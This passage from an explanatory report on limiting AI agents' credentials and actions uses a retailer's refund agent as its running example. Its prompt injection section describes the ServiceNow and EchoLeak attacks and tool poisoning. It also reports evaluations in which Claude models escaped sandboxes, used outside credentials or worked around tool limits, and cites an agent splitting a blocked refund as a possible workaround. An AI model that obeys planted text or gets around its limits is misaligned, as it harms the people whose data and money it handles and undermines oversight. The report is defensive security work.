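| Company's policy for the agent | Private customers only | None | Up to 50 euros |
| Tokens' scopes | All | All | Any amount |
| Applications' record-level rules | No locked records | No locked records | Orders from the last 30 days |
| Overlap | 2,480 | None | Up to 50 euros, on orders from the last 30 days |

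The overlap is what the agent can do when every check works. A thief who copies the worker's tokens and calls the applications directly avoids the company's policy, because only the systems between the agent and the applications enforce it. The thief could read and change 2,980 records and issue refunds of up to 200 euros, or larger ones if the payments service doesn't itself enforce the worker's limit.

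The application enforces its record-level rules on every route. But if the request comes from a service account, the application applies those rules to that account and has no information about the worker. Other systems may have to enforce the rest of the overlap.

| Route | Who enforces the user's rights | Who enforces the company's policy | Who chooses the scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct integration | Application, if workers have their own tokens; otherwise the retailer's code | Retailer's code | Retailer |
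| Model provider's connector | Application, through the worker's token | Provider, according to the administrator's settings | Provider; in some products an administrator can remove scopes |
| Connector platform | Application, if workers have their own tokens; otherwise the retailer's code | Platform or the retailer's code | Whoever registered the OAuth client |
| Self-hosted gateway | Application, or the gateway if the tool uses a shared account | Gateway | Retailer |

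### Why scopes are often too coarse

Scopes would be a good way to enforce the company's limits, because a thief cannot remove them from a stolen token. But few scopes restrict which records a program can access.

Gmail and Outlook scopes can permit more than a task requires. The `gmail.modify` scope, which OpenAI's Gmail connector needs for searching and reading, also lets a program send mail and move messages to the bin. Google's read-only scope still gives access to the entire mailbox. The retailer can't choose a scope that covers only messages from customers with an open ticket.

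Microsoft's `Mail.Read` permission lets a program read mail but not send it, and how much mail it covers depends on who grants it. If a worker delegates it, the program can read the mail she can read herself. If an administrator grants it to a program that runs without a user, the program can read every mailbox in the organisation unless the administrator separately restricts it to certain mailboxes. For the retailer's support staff, the same permission could cover one mailbox or 40.

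Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, argues that an agent needs a permission such as "can read file X in folder Y until time T". An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program send a structured description of the permission it wants instead of a label. The retailer's agent could use it to request permission to refund one order, up to 35 euros. Sweeney points out that the extension provides the structure but no vocabulary for agents, and it helps only if the payments service supports it. His protocol is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, so the retailer can't expect its applications to implement it.

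### What a gateway can narrow

Because a gateway reads every call, it can add limits that the scopes lack. It can hide the tool for changing customer records, remove home addresses from database results before they reach the model, and reject a refund above 50 euros. Amazon Web Services has published such a design. According to Le Fil IA's *Gouvernez l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a machine-written summary of Amazon's guide, the gateway checks a policy before it lists any tools and again before each call, and blocks anything the policy doesn't expressly allow.

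Some products tie such a policy to a person's job. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, a gateway from the security company Hypr. According to Hypr, an agent starts with no permissions and can receive only the tools that its human supervisor's role allows. This would implement two parts of the overlap, the user's rights and the company's policy.

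How well these limits work depends on the tools. A gateway can easily compare a refund with a maximum amount. To check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the email, it has to look up both the order and the customer. If the customer database has one general tool that accepts any query, the gateway has to interpret each query to find out which records and fields it touches. A tool that returns a single customer's record by customer number is much easier to control.

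None of this limits what the token itself permits. Someone who steals the database token from the gateway's store can send requests straight to the database and get the home addresses that the gateway was deleting. The retailer can prevent this only with a check at the database, such as accepting the token only from the gateway's network address.

### Token exchange, field by field

A gateway can reduce what the next system receives by swapping the worker's token for a narrower one before it forwards a call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how to make this swap. Suppose the retailer runs its own refund server, which accepts tokens from the retailer's sign-in system. Before calling that server, the agent's program sends the sign-in system a request with these fields.

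| Field | Required | What it contains for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | The worker's token, which shows on whose behalf the agent is asking |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The kind of token in the previous field |
| `actor_token` | No | A token that identifies the agent |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with an actor token | The kind of token that identifies the agent |
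| `resource` | No | The refund server's address |
| `audience` | No | The refund server's name, as an alternative or addition to its address |
| `scope` | No | The operations the agent wants, here only refunds |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token the agent wants back |

The sign-in system checks the tokens and its own policy, then replies with up to six fields. `access_token` contains the new token, even if it isn't an access token, and `issued_token_type` gives its actual type. `token_type` specifies how to present the token, and the usual value, "Bearer", means that anyone who has the token can use it. `expires_in` gives the token's lifetime in seconds. The reply must include `scope` if the new token's scopes differ from those the agent requested. A `refresh_token` is usually absent, because the program can repeat the exchange while the worker is signed in.

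If the new token is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens, its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer-sign-in",
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "sub": "worker-17",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "exp": 1796000000,
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the audience, and `exp` is the expiry time. The `sub` field identifies the worker, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent using her authority. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. If the request had contained no actor token, the result would have been impersonation, in which the new token identifies only worker 17. The refund server then couldn't distinguish the agent's requests from the worker's, so it couldn't apply a lower refund limit to agents than to people.

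The worker's original token can also contain a `may_act` field, which names the party allowed to act for her. The sign-in system can use it to refuse an exchange by any other agent. But the standard doesn't require this field, or require the sign-in system to authenticate the program requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without such authentication, anyone with a stolen token can swap it for others.

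If a program requests two scopes at two services in one exchange, it is requesting both scopes at both services. An agent that needs to read tickets at the help desk and issue refunds at the refund server should therefore make two separate exchanges.

When one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields nest. Suppose the support agent reads the customer's email and asks a second agent to issue the refund. The outer `act` field identifies the refund agent, and the inner one identifies the support agent. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only" and forbid the refund server to use the inner field when deciding whether to allow the refund. The retailer therefore can't use that field to refuse refund requests started by an agent that reads strangers' mail, although doing so would help against prompt injection.

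The standard doesn't require permissions to shrink at each step either. Otsuka and colleagues consider this essential to delegation, but RFC 8693 leaves it to the sign-in system's policy. Sweeney also describes a weakness reported to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can combine a worker's token from one task with an agent's token from another and receive a correctly signed record of a delegation that never happened. A `may_act` check would stop this if the agent had no right to act for that worker, but not if the same agent worked for all 40.

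Different systems may also record these identities differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards don't define a consistent one. It distinguishes the registered client program, the person who authorises the action and the actor that carries it out. The retailer should check that its refund server reads all three correctly, since a server that ignores `act` treats the agent as the worker.

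### Letting the identity provider decide

The retailer's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to their applications, can issue tokens for the retailer's own refund server, but an outside payments service normally accepts only tokens from its own authorization server. Each worker therefore has to approve a separate connection to the payments service. The identity provider takes no part in these approvals and, according to an IETF draft, cannot see such connections between applications.

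Cross App Access, which Okta developed, gives the identity provider this decision. The Model Context Protocol's version is called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Both use a signed statement called an identity assertion grant, which Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes as confirming that a certain user may reach a certain server through a certain client. A connection works as follows:

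1. The worker signs in to her assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant's program an identity token.
2. The program sends that token back to the identity provider in a token exchange and asks for a grant for the payments service.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and issues a short-lived grant.
4. The program presents the grant to the payments service's authorization server, which returns an access token.
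5. The program calls the payments service with the access token.

The worker sees no consent screen for the payments service, which saves her time and removes the link that a dishonest colleague could send to someone else in a session fixation attack. The Model Context Protocol project says this setup also makes it easier to stop workers from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

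Amazon Web Services tested Cross App Access with its own service for running agents. *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (Le Fil IA, 2026), which summarizes the first part of Amazon's guide, reports that the identity provider, Okta, checked that the agent was active, that the user was assigned to it and that an administrator had linked it to the target. The exchanges added about 0.6 seconds to a request of about 30 seconds. When the testers removed a user's assignment, Okta refused new requests after about a second, and the tokens it had already issued expired within five minutes.

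This method controls who may connect, but other checks have to cover individual actions. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that the official guide to the MCP extension says so explicitly. Once the retailer's agent has connected to the payments service, the identity provider doesn't see whether the agent refunds 35 euros or 3,500. In Amazon's design, the gateway's policy covers the tool calls.

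Few business applications support the method so far. The MCP project declared its extension stable on 18 June 2026 and named seven applications whose servers supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. By early November, Anthropic had added Datadog, Notion and Slack to its list for Claude, with Okta as the only identity provider. Okta (2026) counts more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, but besides applications its list also includes makers of assistants, gateways and sign-in software. SC Media's *Okta*, a report on the company's September conference, describes adoption across the industry as slow.

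None of the ten applications on Anthropic's list is a payments or mail service. The retailer could use the method for its help desk if it had bought that from Atlassian, but it would still need ordinary OAuth or keys elsewhere. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) reports that since 19 November, Okta has accepted sign-ins from other compatible identity providers, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle. Companies using those providers still need Okta, because it issues the tokens for the applications it protects.

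An administrator also has to restrict the older ways of connecting. Anthropic lets a company keep individual sign-in on alongside managed authorization, in which case Claude asks workers to sign in themselves whenever the managed method fails. Workers can also add personal connectors. To prevent a connection like the one between Vercel's employee and Context.ai, a company has to restrict both individual sign-in and personal connectors, and block unapproved programs in the business application itself.

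### A gateway for mixed authentication

Most companies will have to combine several kinds of credential for years. Kumar and colleagues, two of whom give PayPal email addresses, built their gateway to handle such a mix. It had to reach servers that used no authentication, a shared key or full OAuth, as well as systems that required a short-lived key for each user or a credential from the company's internal platform.

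They sorted these methods by whether a person was present. For example, an employee who asks an assistant to summarise her unread mail needs a token for her own mailbox. A program that compiles a team's calendar every night has no user and needs a service account. Both reach the same Office 365 server through the same address, so the gateway has to distinguish them by their tokens.

The gateway never lets an unattended program obtain a token for a person. Without this rule, a configuration error could let the nightly calendar program read an employee's mail. Agents that act for a user can have at most that user's role, while unattended agents get only the role of their service account. Because no user's rights further limit an unattended agent, its service account must have narrow permissions from the start. For instance, the retailer's overnight refund account should not be able to read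 the support mailbox, even if the help desk runs on the same system.

Unattended programs sign in to the gateway with an OAuth method that sends the account's name and password directly. This is a weak point because the IETF says in its current OAuth security guidance that nobody should use that method. The retailer could instead use the client credentials method, in which a program signs in as itself. Kumar and colleagues already use it for some of the applications behind the gateway.

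They also warn about the setting that teams most often get wrong when an agent exchanges a user's token. The sign-in system must check that the first token was meant for the agent's program, but teams often configure it to look for the gateway's name, which appears only in the second token.

The gateway is in production and the company's whole workforce can use it, so the paper is good evidence that a large company can run one gateway for many kinds of credential. But Kumar and colleagues don't report how many permissions it removed or how many calls it refused, so the paper doesn't establish how much the gateway reduces what an agent can do.

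### An application's own permissions or one shared policy

The best argument for direct integration at this step is that the retailer can use every permission setting the application has. GitHub, for example, lets a developer restrict a token to selected repositories. If each of the 5,001 GitHub connections stolen from Composio had covered a single repository, the thief could have reached at most 5,001 repositories, compared with the estimate of about 64,000 given earlier for typical accounts. A platform that offers the same connector to all its customers may request a fixed set of scopes and provide no way to select repositories. The retailer should check which permissions it can limit in each connector, since registering its own OAuth client may restore some of the choice.

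These settings also keep working after someone steals a token, because the application enforces them. The drawback is that the retailer, with four applications and three roles (support worker, team leader and overnight job), has to maintain 12 sets of permissions in four different administration screens. A firm with 100 applications and the same three roles would have 300, and some would soon be out of date.

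An intermediary lets that firm write a rule such as "support agents may not delete records" once and apply it everywhere. It can also impose limits on old applications that offer only a key with full access. But someone still has to map each application's tools to the rule, because the operation may be named "delete" in one application and "archive" or "merge" in another. A mistake in a shared policy also affects more than a mistake in the help desk's settings would, because the policy covers every application.

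The retailer could combine the two methods, using each for the limits it handles best. It could create a role in the payments service that can issue refunds but can't change bank details, and let the gateway impose the 50-euro limit. Someone who stole the token could then issue refunds above 50 euros, but couldn't redirect the retailer's income to another account.

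## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

An agent with a narrow token can still misuse it. If the gateway lets the retailer's agent issue refunds of up to 50 euros, the agent can send 50 euros to a customer who has no claim, then do the same for the next customer. Credential injection doesn't prevent this, because the component that adds the payments key to refund requests also adds it to mistaken ones.

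An agent may misuse its access because an attacker put an instruction in text it reads, or because a step outside its task helps it finish the job. A filter for hostile text can help only in the first case. A rule in ordinary code that blocks an action, such as issuing a refund, works in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the agent attempted the action.

### Prompt injection on the shortest routes

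An agent built into the application it works on is also vulnerable to prompt injection, even though its connection is the most direct possible and no outside platform holds its token.

The agents in Now Assist, part of ServiceNow's software for help desks and other office work, can pass tasks to one another. In a 2025 test, the security firm AppOmni gave an administrator two agents, one to categorise support tickets and one that could read and change records. An attacker whose account could only create tickets then wrote one containing instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator had the first agent categorise this ticket, it called on the second, which copied text from a ticket the attacker couldn't open into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted text got agents to give a user the administrator role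 and to send data out by email.

Both agents had the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. Delegated access therefore worked as intended but still produced a confused deputy.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, would prefer the feature to be off until customers turn it on. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different duties in separate teams, and to use supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, for every tool that changes records or sends mail. An override setting, off by default, can cancel that review. If an administrator turns it on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools without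 approval. The Hacker News (2025) lists the override among the settings to check. AppOmni sells monitoring for such agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions using their mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot send private data to an outside server, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The worker didn't have to open the email or click anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When the worker asked about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot found the email and followed the instructions in it. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, but the email got past it by appearing to address a human reader.

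Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had exploited the flaw. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, whereas ServiceNow's customers have to find and change the settings themselves.

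Willison (2025) had already seen such attacks on a dozen products when he wrote *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. He traces them to a combination of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. The retailer's agent has all three through its customer database, incoming email and mail service. It needs the first two to do its job, but the retailer can restrict the third by letting the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket.

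Hostile instructions can also arrive in a tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. The security firm Ox Security found prompt injection or this kind of "tool poisoning" in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven client programs in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that five did not check the descriptions they received from servers.

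### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Agents sometimes overstep even when nobody directs them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

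Anthropic has also measured how often its models overstep. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

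In a separate evaluation, Siren, Anthropic gave six models routine tasks, again in weakened sandboxes and without the safeguards of its released products. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports misuse of outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Stating the rules of the environment made the models less likely to attempt this misuse. Neither test estimates how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Anthropic nevertheless tells developers in its managed agents documentation that the model's behaviour is not a security control, since a blocked agent may try another route.

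The retailer's agent, for example, could try to refund 80 euros, get an error because the limit is 50, and send two refunds of 40 instead. The retailer might even owe the customer the money. The limit should apply to the total refunded on an order, because a limit on each call allows this workaround.

### How often prompt injections succeed

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of several models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark tests indirect injection, in which the attack arrives in material the agent reads. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

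| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own products with its rivals', but the benchmark came from outside the company, which makes the comparison more credible than a purely internal test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection evaluation it includes. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so none of these figures cover its newest models.

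TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes to OpenAI a figure that implies a 2.87% success rate against the newer GPT-6 Sol. Indirect attacks matter more to the retailer, because its agent gets most of its hostile text by email.

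A model's resistance to attack can vary widely with its environment. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would be consistent with that result.

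Even a low success rate can matter at the retailer's volume. If the retailer receives 500 refund requests a day and one in 1,000 contains an injection, it faces about 183 attacks a year. At a 0.2% success rate, one attack would succeed about every three years. At 3.77%, about seven would succeed each year. The two rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of rate.

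An attacker can also keep trying. If someone sent 1,000 injected emails and each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't fully independent. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the measured success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, not the 3.0% that independent attempts would have produced, probably because some scenarios resist every attempt. The chance for 1,000 emails is therefore probably lower than 86%, but the retailer has no good reason to expect it to be small.

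Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it safer either. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained one version on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another version on 4,282 from the other. Under new attacks, the version trained on more examples did worse, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked at its weakest compared with 11 for the other version, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But when a supplier claims to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks, the retailer should ask how many different techniques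 those attacks used.

### A rule for each kind of action

Since the model will sometimes generate the wrong request, the retailer needs to decide which requests other code will carry out. The decision depends on whether someone can undo the action, how many people it reaches, and how much money or private information is at stake. The limits below are examples.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach and value | Rule in ordinary code |
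|---|---|---|---|
| Read one record | No, once the data has left | One customer's details | Allow only the record of the customer who opened the ticket, at up to 10 records a minute |
| Export in bulk | No | Up to 60,000 customers | Refuse; an employee runs exports in the database itself |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Nobody outside, until someone sends it | Allow, after removing outside images and links |
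| Send a reply | No | One recipient, and whatever the message contains | Send only to the address on the ticket; ask for approval if there is an attachment |
| Change a record | Usually, if the old value survives | One customer | Allow a few harmless fields and keep the old values; ask for approval for an email or delivery address |
| Delete a record | Not reliably | One customer, or many if the tool accepts a list | Refuse; let the agent mark the record, and have an employee delete it later |
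| Refund | Only by asking for the money back | The retailer's money | Allow small refunds to the original card within a daily cap; ask for approval for the rest |

Reading supplies the private data for an attack like EchoLeak, even though it seems the safest action in the table. The rule for reading also works only if the code can verify who opened the ticket. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the code should rely on a signed-in customer account for anything sensitive, or send replies only to the address already on the customer's record.

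Drafts can also leak customer data. If opening a draft loads an image from an outside site, the image's address can carry customer data to whoever runs that site. The code should remove such images before anyone opens the draft.

Each rule needs information that the model can't alter. For example, the program that checks a refund should look up the price in the payments service, because an injected instruction could make the model supply a false price. Where this code can run depends on whether the agent connects through a direct integration or a connector platform.

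| Route | Where these rules run | How someone could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct integration | In the function behind each tool, in a process the agent cannot change | By copying the token and calling the application directly |
| Model provider's connector | In the provider's settings, which can switch off an action or require confirmation; limits on amounts need a rule in the application's MCP server or a gateway | By getting a worker to confirm a bad action |
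| Connector platform that hands out tokens | In the retailer's own code | By copying the token |
| Connector platform that forwards calls | In the platform, if it supports such rules; otherwise in the retailer's code before it calls the platform | By calling the platform with the retailer's API key, if the rules are only in the retailer's code |
| Self-hosted gateway | In the gateway, before it attaches the credential | By using a connection that doesn't pass through the gateway |

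In the first and third routes, the retailer controls all the rules but has to write them itself. The model provider's connector is the weakest for refunds, because its switch allows or forbids the whole tool and cannot limit the refund amount. A retailer that wants to use ChatGPT or Claude for this job should therefore put its own MCP server or gateway in front of the payments service.

Composio's *Agentic AI governance* recommends checking each request against the rules before it goes through, instead of putting the rules in the model's instructions, which it says become easier to override as a session goes on. Composio sells such enforcement, but its advice agrees with Anthropic's. A company can also run the checks itself. Deno, which hosts software for developers, gave its agents access to many of its production systems, where one wrong command could delete a database table. It then released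 its own open-source firewall for agents, described in *Claw Patrol*.

A daily cap needs one counter that every copy of the code shares. If the retailer runs its refund function on two servers and each counts to 100 separately, the agent can issue 200 refunds.

### Separating instructions from data

These rules limit what a hijacked agent can do, and a different design can make hijacking harder in the first place. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL, in which the model that plans the work never reads text from outsiders. When a support worker asks for a refund on the broken kettle, it would work like this:

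1. A planning model sees only the worker's request. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, finds the order number, looks up the order and refunds its price.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the customer's ticket and returns the order number in a fixed format.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that a refund may go only to the card that paid.

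If the ticket also tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent won't send it, because the program has no such step and the model that read the ticket can't call tools. But the attacker can still influence the values in the program. A false order number in the ticket would lead to a refund on the wrong order unless the policy checks that the order belongs to the customer.

With its security guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks. An agent without the defence completed 84%. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for refunds, where a failed task can go to a support worker.

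Support work often depends on what the customer wrote, which is a harder problem. If the worker asks the agent to do whatever the ticket requests, the planning model can't write the program without reading the ticket. The retailer could instead prepare a fixed program for each common request, such as a refund or a change of delivery date, and let the second model choose among them. An injection could then make the model choose the wrong program but could not add a step to it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information to block injections.

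Filters are much easier to add to an existing agent. Composio says its Firewall checks tool results and the agent's actions against the user's intent and the developer's limits, and blocks hidden instructions before the agent reads them. The developer's limits can be ordinary rules like those in the table above. Judging intent is less certain, because the filter has to interpret text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier this way.

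A filter can also block too much. In the Waterloo tests, a detection tool called PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, including information the agent needed. Under one attack, a Qwen3-4B agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its real tasks. The researchers' method, PIPETTE, retrains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average. When not under attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than before retraining. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

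The retailer should ask any filter vendor how many attacks the filter stops when attackers can keep rewriting them, and how many legitimate tasks still finish during an attack. A filter that does well on both is worth adding, but the refund limits have to work even when the filter fails.

### The retailer's refund policy

The retailer could let the agent issue a refund automatically if all of these conditions hold:

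- The order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket and is at most 30 days old.
- All refunds on the order, including this one, come to no more than 50 euros.
- The money goes back to the card that paid.
- The agent has issued fewer than 100 automatic refunds that day.

A refund that fails the first or third condition goes back to the support team as an ordinary ticket, since the agent has probably misunderstood something. A larger refund, or one after the day's first 100, waits for approval. Support workers can approve refunds of up to 200 euros, their own limit, and a team leader decides on anything above that.

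If 8% of the 500 daily requests are above 50 euros, staff have 40 refunds to approve, which takes two hours a day at three minutes each. The cap limits the loss from automatic refunds to 100 × 50, or 5,000 euros a day, even if an attacker controls every one. Without a cap, the loss could reach the 70,000 euros estimated earlier for a stolen payments token.

The cap also means that more refunds need approval. If all 500 requests are valid, 460 of them are within the 50-euro limit, but the agent can issue only 100 of those. The other 360 join the approval queue, which grows to 400 refunds and 20 hours of work. A higher cap would reduce this work but allow a larger loss.

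| Automatic refunds allowed per day | Largest daily loss | Refunds for staff to approve | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 euros | 400 | 20 hours |
| 200 | 10,000 euros | 300 | 15 hours |
| 300 | 15,000 euros | 200 | 10 hours |
| 460 | 23,000 euros | 40 | 2 hours |

The cap of 100 suits a trial in which the agent handles a fifth of the requests. The agent would receive about 100 requests a day, issue 92 refunds automatically and send eight for approval, which takes 24 minutes. Once the retailer knows how often the agent makes mistakes, it can raise the cap. At full volume, a cap of 460 would put 23,000 euros a day at risk, but the refunds go back to customers' own cards, so an outside attacker has little to gain. The retailer could also set an hourly cap, which would stop an attack early and give someone time to investigate.

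### What an approver needs to see

Approval protects the retailer only if the approver checks the request. People who see the same question many times a day tend to stop reading it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for its coding agent, and prefers to let the agent work freely inside a technical boundary so that it asks less often. Huang and colleagues also name approval fatigue as a weakness of MCP clients, but they assume it in their attacks and don't measure it.

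*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts they received. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the systems also raised alerts about harmless prescriptions. But someone who has correctly approved 50 harmless requests from an agent may approve the next one without checking it, even if it is harmful.

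The retailer's choice of cap therefore affects workers' attention as well as their time. If its 40 support workers share the approvals equally, each handles one a day when there are 40 and ten when there are 400. The retailer can measure how well workers check requests by occasionally adding test refunds that they should reject and counting how many they approve. The code must block these refunds even when a worker approves them.

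The approval screen can hide an attack even from someone who reads carefully. Huang and colleagues found that in Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, users had to scroll sideways to see the full values of a tool's inputs. An attacker could place stolen data beyond the visible part and rely on the user to click "Approve". For a refund, the approver should see the following on one screen, without scrolling:

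- the customer, the order and its price
- the amount of the refund and the card that will receive it
- earlier refunds to this customer
- the customer's own message, clearly marked as text from outside
- the rule that stopped the automatic refund

Ordinary code should fill in the first three items from the customer database and the payments service. If the model instead writes a summary for the approver, an injected instruction can alter that summary as easily as it can alter the refund. The screen should have a "Reject" button that takes no more effort to use than "Approve", and the retailer's log should record who made the decision.

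The approval must also apply only to the refund the worker saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval for 80 euros and then request 180. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a strict way to prevent this for changes to cloud infrastructure. One system approves an exact operation and signs a certificate for it, and a separate broker checks the certificate before it obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change. Applied to refunds, the broker would check that:

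1. the signature is genuine, and the order, amount and card match the approved ones
2. the approval hasn't expired and nobody has withdrawn it
3. the retailer's rules are the same as when the worker approved
4. the order is still in the state the worker saw, so nobody has refunded it in the meantime
5. nobody has used this approval before

If the broker crashes and may already have sent the refund, it treats the approval as used unless it can prove that no refund went out. The customer might have to wait for a second approval, but can't receive the money twice. The design protects the retailer only if the payments service rejects refunds from everyone except the broker. If a developer leaves an old payments key where the agent can use it, for example, the agent can issue a refund without approval.

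## Recording what the agent did and for whom

An approval is evidence later only if the retailer kept a record of who gave it and for what. Months after a refund, a reviewer may have to find out whether a worker, the agent or a thief issued it. To do that, they need to reconstruct:

- the person the agent was working for
- the agent and its version
- the instruction, and any text from outside that the agent read
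- the tool call and its arguments
- the policy decision and the rule behind it
- any approval, and who gave it
- the credential used
- the application's response

Suppose the kettle refund came after the day's first 100 automatic refunds, so a second support worker had to approve it. The retailer's code could write this record:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T14:20:31Z",
  "trace": "7c1e5a0f92b84d6ea3b0c4d8f1e62a97",
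  "person": "worker-17",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "agent_version": { "model": "model-name", "prompt": "9c2f", "tools": "3ab1" },
  "instruction": "Refund the broken kettle on ticket 58213",
  "outside_text": ["ticket-58213"],
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "A-20417", "amount_eur": 35 },
  "policy": { "version": 12, "decision": "ask", "rule": "daily-cap-100" },
  "approval": { "by": "worker-23", "time": "2026-11-12T14:19:58Z" },
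  "credential": "payments-refund-role, token 5d81",
  "response": { "status": 200, "refund": "R-88140" }
}
```

The version includes short fingerprints of the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools, because a change to either can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same. The credential entry identifies the token without containing it. The record leaves out the model's explanation for the refund, since an attacker could have dictated it.

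The code should also record refused calls. If an email with injected instructions makes the agent try five forbidden refunds before it finds a permitted one, the refusals are the best clue to what happened.

### What each log contains

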